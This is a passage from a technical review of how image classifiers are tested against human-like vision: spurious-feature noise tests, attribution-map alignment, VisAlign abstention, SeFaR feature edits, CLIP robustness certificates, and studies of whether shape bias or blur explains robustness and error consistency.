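where σ sets the strength of the noise and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. Core accuracy is the accuracy that remains when the noise covers the spurious regions.

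An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drake images correctly. Noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered its accuracy by at most 4.6 points, while noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5. Overall, though, noise on core and spurious regions caused similar losses for the four ordinary networks in the 2021 study. In the follow-up's comparison of 42 models, transformers were more sensitive to spurious regions than convolutional networks were, and CLIP transformers used without further training were highly sensitive. Adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious regions, which agrees with the background-swap results.

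High core accuracy can be misleading because a network may tolerate noise well anywhere in the image. Moayeri and colleagues therefore compared the losses from the two regions and adjusted for overall noise tolerance. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their list of spurious features is incomplete. It is especially likely to miss patterns that only ordinary networks use, because the features come from a robust network. Using a spurious feature is also not always a mistake. A flame can be so bright that it hides the matchstick, and the flame is then good evidence that a matchstick is there.

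### Comparing heat maps with human maps

Researchers have also used games called Clicktionary and ClickMe to collect maps of the regions that people find useful for recognising an object. They compare these with a network's heat maps of estimated influence, known as attribution maps. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) ranks the pixels by importance in both maps and computes the correlation between the rankings, known as Spearman's ρ. People don't agree perfectly either. When the researchers split the participants into two random groups, the groups' maps had a correlation of 0.66, so the score is

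alignment = (average ρ between model and human maps) / 0.66

A raw correlation of 0.33 therefore gives an alignment of 0.5.

Among ordinarily trained networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy aligned less with the human maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same trade-off after shrinking the maps by a factor of 16, so differences in fine detail don't explain it. Training a network to match the human maps increases its alignment.

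The human maps favour the front or face of an object, so a network that recognised a cow by its legs would score poorly, even though legs are good evidence. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) also found with the Clicktionary maps that people's strategies vary, and averaging the maps hides this.

A high overlap is weak evidence too, because several patterns can share a region. Singla and Feizi show a heat map that covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it. They had to exaggerate the feature to see that the network was responding to the wires.

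A more basic objection is that a map can change while the prediction stays the same. Many attribution maps use the gradient of the class score, and a function's slope can change a great deal while its value hardly moves. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and someone adds this term to a network's score for "cow":

0.01 · sin(800x)

Adding 0.01 · sin(800x) to the network's score, where x is the value of one pixel, changes the score by at most 0.01, which rarely affects the answer. But it changes the slope by 8 · cos(800x), which can be as large as 8, so a map based on slopes may show that pixel as the most important one in the image. Someone who wanted a network to look well aligned could add such terms for the pixels on the cow's face. They could also manipulate the image instead of the network, since raising x by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, turns a slope of +8 into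 almost −8. Maps made by covering parts of the image and recording the change in output avoid this problem, although the covered images may look unlike anything in the training set.

### When people would decline to answer

All these tests assume that the image has a correct class. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *VisAlign*, also tested whether models abstain when people would. Their 900 test images involve ten familiar mammals, including zebras, elephants and tigers, and fall into three groups:

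- Images to classify: ordinary photographs, animals in unlikely surroundings, and photographs with adversarial perturbations.
- Images to decline: unrelated objects, hybrids such as a zebra with an elephant's head, close relatives such as donkeys, and drawings or sculptures.
- Uncertain images: cropped or degraded pictures, each labelled by 134 people who could also choose not to name an animal.

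A model's output is a probability for each mammal and one for abstaining. Lee and colleagues compare these probabilities q with the human answers p using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for completely different ones:

h(p, q) = √( ½ · Σ_i (√p_i − √q_i)² )

They chose this distance partly to distinguish a model that divides its probability between "tiger" and abstaining from one that spreads it over several animals. In its standard form, the distance can't do this when all the people agree, because if everyone says "tiger", it reduces to √(1 − √q_tiger), which doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability. It is more informative for images on which people disagree.

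Every model was less aligned on pictures that showed objects in unlikely surroundings. With one simple method of abstaining, DenseNet's distance rose from 0.094 on ordinary photographs to 0.258 on these pictures, and ViT's rose from 0.261 to 0.556. An image generator made these pictures, so their style may account for some of the increase.

A high score on those pictures did not mean that a model abstained when it should. The best score, 0.224, came from a DenseNet whose distance was 0.997 in all four categories of images to decline, which means that it almost never abstained. A separate reliability score gives 1 point for a good decision and subtracts a penalty for a harmful mistake. Judging from its scores under different penalties, the best combination of model and abstention method still made 257 such mistakes on the 900 images. These were small models from 2023, trained on about 1,100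 images per class, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

### Editing one feature at a time

Image generators can now change one part of a photograph on request. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether a network still meets a requirement after a change that shouldn't matter. One requirement for a driving network is that the car must not accelerate if there is a vehicle within 10 metres in front of it in the same lane. The vehicle's colour is irrelevant.

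Write N for the network, P(x) for the condition on the image, and Q(N(x)) for the required behaviour. Δ(x, f) is the image after an edit to feature f. The network is robust if, for every image x and irrelevant feature f,

(P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))) ⇒ (P(Δ(x, f)) ⇒ Q(N(Δ(x, f))))

If the network meets the requirement on the original image, it must also meet it on the edited image, as long as the condition still holds.

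An expert first arranges the irrelevant features in trees, for example with "colour" under "vehicle in front" and "blue" under "colour". SeFaR starts near the top, uses an image editor to vary one feature and leave everything else unchanged, and keeps the edited images on which the network fails. A vision-language model then describes how each of these images differs from its original. SeFaR groups similar descriptions, picks the most common ones, and tests those features more closely in the next round. This can uncover features that the expert didn't list, such as the colour teal, which caused failures when applied to vehicles.

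The researchers tested a driving network, an obstacle detector for a NASA rover and a network that labels terrain on Mars. These aren't all image classifiers, but the method would work the same way for one. For each feature, they edited each of 100 images ten times. The driving network failed 39.7% of tests when they turned the vehicle in front green, and 10.5% when they turned it into a truck. For the rule against steering left from the leftmost lane, the network passed only 9.7% of tests after unrestricted changes to the background. It failed 29.1% of tests for the same rule when they changed just the lighting.

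Across the reported features, 16.3% of tests failed on average. The researchers left out several combinations of feature and requirement that had produced no failures in the first round, so this average isn't an estimate of how often the networks fail in general.

SeFaR mainly assumes that the expert is right about which features are irrelevant and that the editor changes only the feature it was asked to change. Automatic checks found that 93.4% of edited images still met the condition. The figure was only 84.3% for background changes under one driving rule, although the researchers inspected some of those images and concluded that the checker was often wrong. Even a valid edit may leave faint traces that affect the network. Running images through the editor without changing the feature would help measure this effect, much as Mixed-Same does for pasted objects. Passing the test shows only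 that the network handled the features and edits that were tried.

### Certificates for a change described in words

A test can find failures but can't rule them out. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) computes exactly how far a described change can go before a CLIP-type model changes its answer.

Such a model turns the image into a list of numbers z of length 1, called an embedding, and does the same for a text about each class. The prediction is the class whose text embedding u_c has the largest product with z. To describe a change, the user writes two texts that differ only in the relevant attribute, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a triangular gyoza". The embeddings of these texts span a plane. The method splits z into a part of length r inside the plane and a part z⊥ at right angles to it, then rotates the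 first part and keeps the second fixed:

γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥

Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane, and the angle φ measures how far the change has gone. The lead of class c over class k then has the form

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C are constants for that image and pair of classes. The prediction can change only where one of these leads is zero, and those angles can be calculated directly. For one picture of a gyoza, with the full change scaled to 1, the prediction stayed "gyoza" up to 0.77 of the way to "triangular" and then became "samosa". Adding "on a plate" never changed it.

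The calculation is exact for the embeddings. Whether it holds for pictures depends on two assumptions. The first is that the product of two embeddings measures how strongly an attribute is present. The second is that the embeddings of a matching image and text are never more than some distance δ apart. To allow for that mismatch, the method certifies an angle only if

m(φ) > δ‖u_c − u_k‖

for every rival class k. This is demanding. Since γ(φ) has length 1, the lead can never exceed ‖u_c − u_k‖, so the method can't certify anything if δ is 1 or more. Two embeddings of length 1 are that far apart when their product is 0.5, which means that every matching image and text would need a product above 0.5. Yang and colleagues tried a range of values for δ but didn't estimate the real one, and they note that the bound becomes conservative when image and text embeddings lie far apart.

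They also compared the certificates with sequences of images that showed the change. The measure was the share of the range over which the prediction stayed the same. For background changes in generated pictures of pets, the new method's figure differed from the image-based estimate by 7.3 percentage points on average, compared with 10.2 for an earlier method. For backgrounds in real photographs of aircraft, the new method using only text did slightly worse than the earlier one, with a difference of 14.9 points compared with 13.0.

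### One cow, two backgrounds

Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a cow in a field "cow" with 90% probability. Someone then replaces the field with a beach but leaves the cow unchanged, and the probability of "cow" falls to 40%, while "camel" gets the other 60%. A person would say "cow" both times. The table shows what each method would record.

| Method | Result for the cow |
|---|---|
| Background swap | If the classifier is right with a different field and wrong with the beach, the image adds to the background gap. |
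| Core and spurious features | The method doesn't use the beach picture. It adds noise to the grass in the original and records whether "cow" is still the answer. |
| Attribution overlap | The score compares a heat map with the regions people marked. It can be high for both pictures, even though one answer is wrong. |
| VisAlign | With "cow" as a class, the distance from the human answer rises from 0.23 to 0.61. |
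| SeFaR | The requirement is "if the image shows a cow, answer 'cow'". The beach picture is a failed test, which SeFaR links to the background. |
| Certificate | For a CLIP-type model, the result is how far the embedding can move from "a cow in a field" towards "a cow on a beach" before the answer changes. The real beach picture may lie elsewhere. |

A classifier that relied on a non-robust feature in the cow's coat would pass the background-swap test, because the feature moves to the beach with the cow and the output stays "cow".

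## Whether shape-preferring models are more robust

Researchers have studied the link between human-like evidence and robustness mostly through shape bias, since the cue-conflict test works on almost any image classifier. The claim that increasing shape bias makes networks more robust goes back to Geirhos and colleagues' paper on texture bias. They argued that noise, rain and snow disrupt local texture more easily than an object's shape. Falling snow, for example, hides the pattern of a cow's coat before it hides the cow's outline. Geirhos and colleagues thought this might also explain why people cope so well with distorted images.

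### What training on stylised images achieved

Training on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted photographs, raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues then tested the retrained network on photographs with added noise, lower contrast, filtered detail and other distortions. It did better than the ordinary network on almost all of them and came close to human accuracy, although it had seen none of these distortions in training. Blur was the exception, and the researchers suggest this was because the paintings contained too much fine detail and the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

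They also report results on ImageNet-C, a standard test with 15 types of corruption at five strengths each. For each type c, the corruption error compares a network's mistakes with those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet)

Here E_s,c is the share of images misclassified at strength s for type c. The mean over all 15 types is expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

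| ResNet-50 training | Accuracy, clean images | Mean corruption error | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.1% | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.2% | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 |
| Both, then ordinary images again | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 |

On corrupted images, the network with a shape bias of 81% did about as well on average as the ordinary one, but no better. It made fewer mistakes on noisy images but more on blurred, brightened and compressed ones. This comparison slightly understates its robustness, because corruption error includes mistakes the network would also make on clean images, where its accuracy was 16 points lower than the ordinary network's.

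Training on both ordinary and stylised images brought the clear improvement, reducing the error for 13 of the 15 corruption types. Kim and colleagues later measured a shape bias of only 36.6% for a ResNet-50 trained on both. Training on both also helped object detection, raising the score to 74.0, while a detector built on the stylised-only network scored 70.6, against 70.7 for the ordinary one. The stylised-only network had the strongest shape bias but did not gain the most, which suggests that shape preference was not the source of these gains.

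Besides changing shape bias, stylised training shows the network a much greater variety of colours and surfaces, which could improve robustness by itself. The original interpretation still appears in the literature, for example in the review of earlier work in *ODF-Net* (2026).

### Stylisation without shape, and shape without stylisation

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations. They used 20 ImageNet classes and a small network, ResNet-18. They turned each photograph into an edge map, which shows only white contours on black, to teach shape without changing style. They also stylised the edge maps, and blended stylised edge maps with the original photographs to restore natural textures.

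Each network trained first on one of these special sets, then on the same set plus ordinary photographs. All reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences on corrupted images don't simply reflect differences in ordinary accuracy. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the resulting shape bias, and the average accuracy over the 15 corruption types.

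| Special training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

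Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. Training on the blended images gave the best accuracy on corrupted images, with only 22 shape answers. All four networks trained on stylised images did better than the two that weren't. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produced the robustness and that the increase in shape bias was a by-product. Taking styles from other ImageNet photographs instead of paintings worked nearly as well.

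They measured shape bias by counting shape answers, which makes the edge network more shape-biased than the stylised one. The usual ratio reverses that order because the stylised network gave almost no texture answers. Their conclusion holds either way, since even by the ratio, edge maps more than tripled shape bias without improving robustness, and the most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias of the six. With only 100 images, the small differences in the table mean little.

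Edge maps are also an odd way to teach shape, because they may train a network to look for thin, crisp outlines, which many corruptions damage. The edge network did better than the ordinary one under speckle noise (67.8% against 61.3%) but worse on frosted images (61.0% against 66.6%) and pixelated ones (70.9% against 78.5%). The experiment is good evidence that a preference for shape isn't enough to make a network robust to corruptions, but weaker evidence that a sturdier way of recognising shape wouldn't help.

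In another experiment, Mummadi and colleagues froze nearly all of a trained network and adjusted only the numbers that rescale and shift its features. Adjusting these on blurred photographs raised the ordinary network's accuracy on such photographs from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adjusting them on stylised photographs instead raised its shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The method is impractical as a defence because the network has to train on the corruption it will face. But the results suggest that ordinary training produces both robust features and shape features but gives them little weight. Hermann and colleagues had similarly found that networks encode more about shape than their answers reflect.

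### Corruptions that favour texture

In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) found that shape-based networks do not do better on every kind of corruption, although they should if shape survives distortion better than texture does. They selected 64 animal classes and 64 classes of manufactured objects from ImageNet and trained two ResNet-50s. They replaced about half the training photographs with versions that keep mainly contours for one network, and with photographs cut into squares and shuffled, which keep mainly texture, for the other.

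The shape-trained network was more accurate on average, at 45.6% against 41.3%, and on ten of the 15 corruption types. It was less accurate on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends the image. These corruptions damage contours more than surface patterns.

| Corruption | Shape-trained | Texture-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 25.7% | 15.4% |
| Snow | 39.5% | 28.3% |
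| Pixelation | 55.7% | 47.2% |
| Defocus blur | 42.4% | 42.7% |
| Zoom blur | 44.2% | 50.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% |

This comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained network, so it shows which cue helps against which corruption, but not whether training for shape beats ordinary training. The pattern recurred when Qiu and colleagues used a different method. They trained networks to give consistent answers when photographs changed in colour, when they were shifted or rotated, or both. Colour changes should discourage reliance on texture, and shifts and rotations should discourage reliance on exact shape. The network trained with shifts and rotations was again better on every kind of blur and on elastic distortion. The network trained with both kinds of change had the highest average, at 61.5%, against 58.1% for colour changes alone and 55.4% for shifts and rotations alone.

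Which cue is more useful also depends on the class. When networks had only one cue to learn from, shape was much better than texture for recognising corrupted images of manufactured objects (34% against 19%), but texture was slightly better than shape for animals (28% against 25%). Qiu and colleagues suggest that a manufactured object's function largely determines its shape, whereas a horse and a zebra have nearly the same outline.

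One network can use either shape or texture. It has three output branches, trained to favour shape, favour texture and balance the two, and a further component sets each branch's weight for each image. Its mean corruption error was 57.4, lower than the 60.7 for a version with three identical branches and the 63.0 for stylised training. On blurred images, the texture branch received the largest weight. A fixed preference for shape seems to work less well than using whichever cue the corruption has left intact.

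*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found the opposite for noise. Among networks trained with different augmentations, those with more shape bias usually did better on unfamiliar styles but worse on a group of noise tests. The two studies used different test images and different ways of producing shape-biased networks, so the relation between shape bias and robustness to noise probably depends on the training method.

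Some newer methods are based on the assumption that a preference for shape makes models more robust. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) added two training objectives that they expected to encourage the use of shape. Average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 68.3% to 68.6% with one objective and 69.1% with the other, while an existing method that changes the network's layers reached 70.3%. Accuracy under noise fell slightly with each objective. They didn't measure shape bias, so the small average gains can't be attributed to it.

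### Shape bias and noise while CLIP trains

Another way to look for the link is to follow a single network as it trains. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed a mid-sized transformer CLIP through 65 passes over its training data. At each stage, they measured its texture bias on the cue-conflict images by checking whether it placed each image closer to text naming the shape class or the texture class. They also measured how much of its accuracy it lost on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, when they added Gaussian noise.

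The model's sensitivity to noise and its reliance on texture both peaked early and then declined, with a correlation of 0.618 during training. The researchers propose a shared mechanism, in which the model first learns low-level patterns and later moves to more abstract, shape-based ones.

Two quantities that both decline during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. The model also became more accurate during training, and accuracy correlated with both texture bias (−0.737) and noise sensitivity (−0.441). The correlation between texture bias and noise sensitivity after controlling for accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.48. This is suggestive, but it comes from one training run and one type of noise.

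Noise sensitivity correlated more strongly (0.836) with a different measure, which compares the model's responses with people's judgements of image quality. The model's agreement with people about how degraded a picture looked was highest at the stage when noise reduced its accuracy most. A model can therefore become less robust as it becomes more like people in one respect.

### One architecture, 48 ways of training

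Comparing many networks can show whether the link between shape bias and robustness holds beyond a particular training method. But architectures differ in both, so a correlation may come from the architecture. Gavrikov and Keuper, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), avoided this problem by comparing 48 versions of ResNet-50. All were trained only on ImageNet, but by different methods, including augmentation, stylised images, self-supervision, newer training recipes and adversarial training at various strengths.

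They measured each network's shape bias and its accuracy on four groups of tests: ordinary photographs, corrupted or naturally difficult photographs, changes of concept such as sketches, and images altered to fool the network. They ran every test on the same system and prepared the images the same way, because these details often differ between published scores and can change the results considerably. For example, Hermann and colleagues give a shape bias of 42.9% for the original AlexNet but 26.9% for an implementation in different software.

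Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared when all the networks had the same architecture. Across the 48 networks, those with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy on the corrupted and difficult images. Among the adversarially trained networks, this accuracy rose with shape bias up to a point and then fell.

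Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of the biases they tested, including measures of the spatial frequencies a network uses, explains generalisation as a whole on its own, though they allow that shape bias might help in combination with something else. Their result for corruptions fits the experiments with edge maps. Stylised images and other varied training data can improve robustness considerably, but how often the network chooses shape doesn't predict the size of the improvement.

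### Sketches, paintings and new photographs

The evidence that shape preference helps is stronger for images that lack their usual texture. Gavrikov and Keuper found that, among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated with only one kind of generalisation, and only moderately. This was accuracy on changes of concept, such as hand-drawn sketches, cartoons, paintings and toys.

Stylised training gives the clearest example. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, it changed accuracy as follows:

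| Test images | Ordinary training | Stylised training |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 25.0% | 43.4% |
| Cartoons, paintings and other renditions | 28.9% | 38.4% |
| New photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet | 84.9% | 85.1% |

The gain on sketches is large and easy to explain. A pencil drawing of a cow doesn't show the texture of its coat, so a network that relies on that texture will fail. But part of the gain may come from familiarity with the style, since the training images took their styles from paintings and the tests include art. Some of the networks Gavrikov and Keuper tested had been trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which was also one of their concept tests.

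The advantage disappears on photographs. Stylised training made almost no difference to accuracy on the new photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper saw notable improvements on ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult natural photographs, only in strongly texture-biased networks. The best of these had a shape bias of 17%. Texture bias didn't guarantee success, since the most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, scored 10.4 points lower than the best.

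A shape-biased network may be no more robust than other networks, even to alterations that remove texture and leave some contours. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images altered so heavily that people can no longer recognise the object, although the attacked network still gives its original answer. The alterations destroy texture before edges, so a vision transformer was expected to use the remaining edges better than a second convolutional network. Instead, on images made to preserve one convolutional network's answer, the transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its clean accuracy than the second convolutional network did, at all but the mildest alteration strengths. The edges survived only in part, however, so this was a hard test of shape recognition.

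### Attacks and the effect of adversarial training

An attacker looks for whatever the classifier is sensitive to. A classifier that relies on contours may still be sensitive to tiny changes in the pixels along them, even if shape is stable under rain and snow.

Qiu and colleagues tested classifiers against attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.03, nearly twice the usual ImageNet limit if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Stylised training raised accuracy under these attacks from 35.0% to 40.8%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two photographs and isn't designed to make models rely on shape, reached 47.8%. Their own network, which has separate shape and texture branches, reached 59.3%.

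These figures are weak evidence about adversarial robustness, because the attack took only one step along the gradient. Multi-step attacks of this size usually reduce an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy to almost zero, but the ordinary network here kept more than a third of its accuracy.

Gavrikov and Keuper used projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack. They found no significant correlation between shape bias and accuracy under attack among networks without adversarial training. The best performers were all adversarially trained, and the most robust of these had a shape bias of around 50%. Beyond that point, robustness fell as shape bias rose.

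Any correlation between shape preference and robustness is hard to interpret, mainly because adversarial training raises both. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) attributes part of the robustness of adversarially trained networks to smoother filters that block pixel-level noise. Most units in these networks did not strongly favour shape or texture, but detected simple, low-level features useful for both. Kim and colleagues found that the rise in shape preference on cue-conflict images mostly disappears on images that show each cue separately.

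A strong shape bias doesn't require adversarial training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks whose training images imitate the development of human vision. These networks had a stronger shape bias than an adversarially trained network and were much quicker to train. On another set of test images, they grouped pictures by abstract shape. The adversarially trained network, like an ordinary one, grouped them mainly by the surrounding scene, so resistance to small perturbations evidently doesn't depend on organising images by shape.

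### A correlation across 118 models

The largest study of attacks does report a positive link between shape preference and robustness. Hoak and colleagues compared the robust accuracy of 118 models under AutoAttack with their scores on 106 benchmarks. Average neural and behavioural similarity predicted robust accuracy poorly, and average performance on engineering tasks, such as recognising objects in distorted images, explained at most 27% of the variation.

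Some individual benchmarks did much better, and several of the best concern shape and texture. Two measure how well a network's internal activity predicts the responses of early visual cortex to pictures of natural textures. Three others come from cue-conflict tests. One scores shape answers on the images of Geirhos and colleagues, and the other two are shape bias and the share of shape answers, as Hermann and colleagues defined them.

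All three cue-conflict scores go up when a model names the shape, so a positive correlation with robust accuracy means that models that choose shape more often tend to be more robust. The paper's conclusion is easy to misread as the opposite, because it describes the best predictors as benchmarks that assess a model's "preference for texture information over shape". The two cortical benchmarks don't measure that preference either, since they compare internal activity rather than answers.

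Hoak and colleagues used weak attacks, with limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, to keep the models' scores spread out, since stronger attacks would have left many near zero. But under such weak attacks, robust accuracy depends partly on how accurate the model was to begin with. A poorly trained network will have low robust accuracy and may also name few shapes correctly, which would produce a correlation without any special link between shape and robustness.

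Adversarially trained models could also be responsible. Judging by their names, about a dozen of the 118 had trained on attacked images in some form, and Hoak and colleagues didn't analyse them separately. A dozen is enough to matter. Suppose that shape bias and robust accuracy are unrelated among the other 106 models, and also among these 12, but that the 12 have higher averages on both. If p is their share of the sample, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences in the two averages, measured in standard deviations within each group, the correlation across all the models is

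r = p(1 − p)d₁d₂ / √[(1 + p(1 − p)d₁²)(1 + p(1 − p)d₂²)]

If 12 of the 118 models differ from the rest by an average of two standard deviations in shape bias and four in robust accuracy, that difference alone gives a correlation of about 0.40. The real differences may be larger or smaller, but a fairly strong correlation could arise even if shape preference had no effect on robustness. The sample also mixes small convolutional networks with large transformers trained on captions, which differ in much more than shape bias.

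In the closest available check, Gavrikov and Keuper found no correlation between shape bias and robustness to attack once they excluded adversarially trained networks. This result is inconclusive because their attack may have left the remaining networks with too little accuracy for any differences to show. A better test would apply Hoak and colleagues' weaker attacks to the same ResNet-50s, exclude the adversarially trained ones, and control for each network's accuracy on clean images.

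## Blur and spatial frequency as a rival explanation

Shape bias predicts robustness poorly, perhaps because a network can prefer shape without being any better at recognising it. Removing fine detail from an image removes most of the texture but largely preserves the outline. A classifier that ignores fine detail, or never receives it, could therefore favour shape over texture in the cue-conflict test, as humans do, without having learned more about what objects look like. It might also be harder to fool if attacks work mainly through fine detail.

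### Coarse and fine patterns

Any image is a sum of striped patterns that differ in width, direction and strength. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry broad areas, such as a dark cow against a pale field, and high frequencies carry details such as the hairs of its coat. Each cycle needs at least two pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide can contain at most 112 cycles. An octave is a doubling of frequency, for example from 28 to 56 cycles per image.

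A low-pass filter weakens high frequencies and keeps low ones. The most common is Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. If σ is the width of the blur and W the width of the image, both in pixels, the blur multiplies the strength of a pattern with f cycles per image by

exp(−2π²σ²f² / W²)

With σ = 2.5 and W = 224, this leaves 96% of a pattern with 4 cycles, 62% of one with 14, 15% of one with 28 and almost nothing of one with 56. Shrinking the image has a similar effect, since an image 64 pixels wide can't hold more than 32 cycles.

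Low frequency and shape are different things. The sharp edge of a cow's back contains high frequencies, and the large patches on a black-and-white cow are a low-frequency texture. But fur and elephant skin consist mostly of fine detail, so blur usually removes more of the texture than of the shape.

### An image generator as a classifier

The dispute over blur grew out of work on text-to-image models, which learn to produce a picture from a description. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used three of these models as classifiers without training them any further. If every class c is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

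p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c)

so the best answer is the class whose description makes the image x most probable.

Two of the models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. They don't provide p(x | c) directly, but how well they reconstruct an image gives an estimate of it. The researchers added noise to a test image, had the model remove it using a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat", and measured the squared difference between the result and the original. They did this for every class at various noise levels and chose the class with the smallest weighted average difference. The third model, Parti, builds an image piece by piece and provides p(x | c) directly.

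They used the model-vs-human benchmark, which has 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy and blurred photographs, and the cue-conflict images. Ninety people had classified these images after seeing each one for 200 milliseconds. Shape bias was 99% for Imagen, 96% for people, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. Imagen's mistakes also resembled people's more than those of any earlier model did, with an error consistency of 0.31.

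These results seemed to support an old theory that people recognise objects with the help of an internal model of how the world produces images. But Jaini and colleagues also suspected that fine detail played a part. Imagen matched people on blurred images and did badly on images containing only fine detail. Across all the models they compared, shape bias correlated with accuracy on blurred images (r = 0.59).

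The researchers thought that the noise used to train diffusion models might teach them to ignore fine textures. To test this, they trained and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise. The noise made the network choose shape more often, raising its shape bias from 21% to 78%, but its accuracy on the benchmark fell from 56% to 43%. Its mistakes also became less like people's, with error consistency falling from 0.21 to 0.18.

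### Counting shared mistakes

Two classifiers with the same accuracy may fail on different images. Error consistency measures whether they tend to fail on the same ones. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) explains that errors are the most informative trials, because people and networks both get most images right and so agree on most of them even if they use different methods.

The measure is Cohen's kappa, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong:

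κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose a person and a model each classify 100 images and get 80 right. With independent errors, they would both be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so p_exp is 0.68. If they are actually both wrong on 8 images, they are both right on 68, and p_obs is 0.76. Then κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.25. A score of 1 would mean they were wrong on exactly the same images, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance.

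Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two classifiers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of results that one classifier would have to copy from the other if it produced the rest independently. In the example, the model behaves as if it copied a quarter of the person's successes and failures.

This interpretation doesn't hold when the accuracies differ. If the model got 95 of 100 images right and the person got 80, kappa couldn't exceed 0.35, even if the person also got wrong all five images the model did. If the model got every image right, kappa would be zero.

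Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues recalculated the benchmark scores of 52 models on random resamples of the trials. People still agreed with each other more than models agreed with people, but each model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier, whereas each condition in the benchmark has between 160 and 640 images. A difference in kappa of a few hundredths between two models therefore means little.

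### Blurring an unchanged model

As a classifier, Imagen received images only 64 pixels wide, a limit unrelated to generating pictures. Wolff and colleagues suspected that this low resolution alone might explain its human-like results. They tested this by blurring the test images before an OpenCLIP model classified them, without changing the model's parameters. In another condition, they shrank the images to 64 pixels and enlarged them again.

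| Classifier | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, sharp images | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| Same model, images shrunk to 64 pixels | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Same model, blurred images (σ = 2.5) | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |

Blurring raised the model's shape bias to the human level and its error consistency above Imagen's, but lowered its accuracy by 6 points. Error consistency rose across the benchmark's different kinds of distortion. Blurring also made most of the other models tested more human-like. More blur always raised shape bias, but error consistency peaked and then fell. With a blur of σ = 3, an ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80%, slightly above what Jaini and colleagues had achieved by retraining a ResNet-50 with noise.

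Earlier researchers had trained networks on blurred images, in some cases with images that sharpened over time. Wolff and colleagues point out that one group's blur-trained networks had error consistencies well below 0.2. Training may teach a network to cope with blur, which would remove the mistakes that make it resemble people.

They also had an algorithm search for the filter that would maximise error consistency. The algorithm could weaken or strengthen each frequency separately, but it still produced a low-pass filter, with an error consistency of 0.38. This figure is probably too high, because the filter had 12,544 adjustable values and the researchers fitted and tested it on the same set of fewer than 12,000 images. They penalised complicated filters to limit overfitting.

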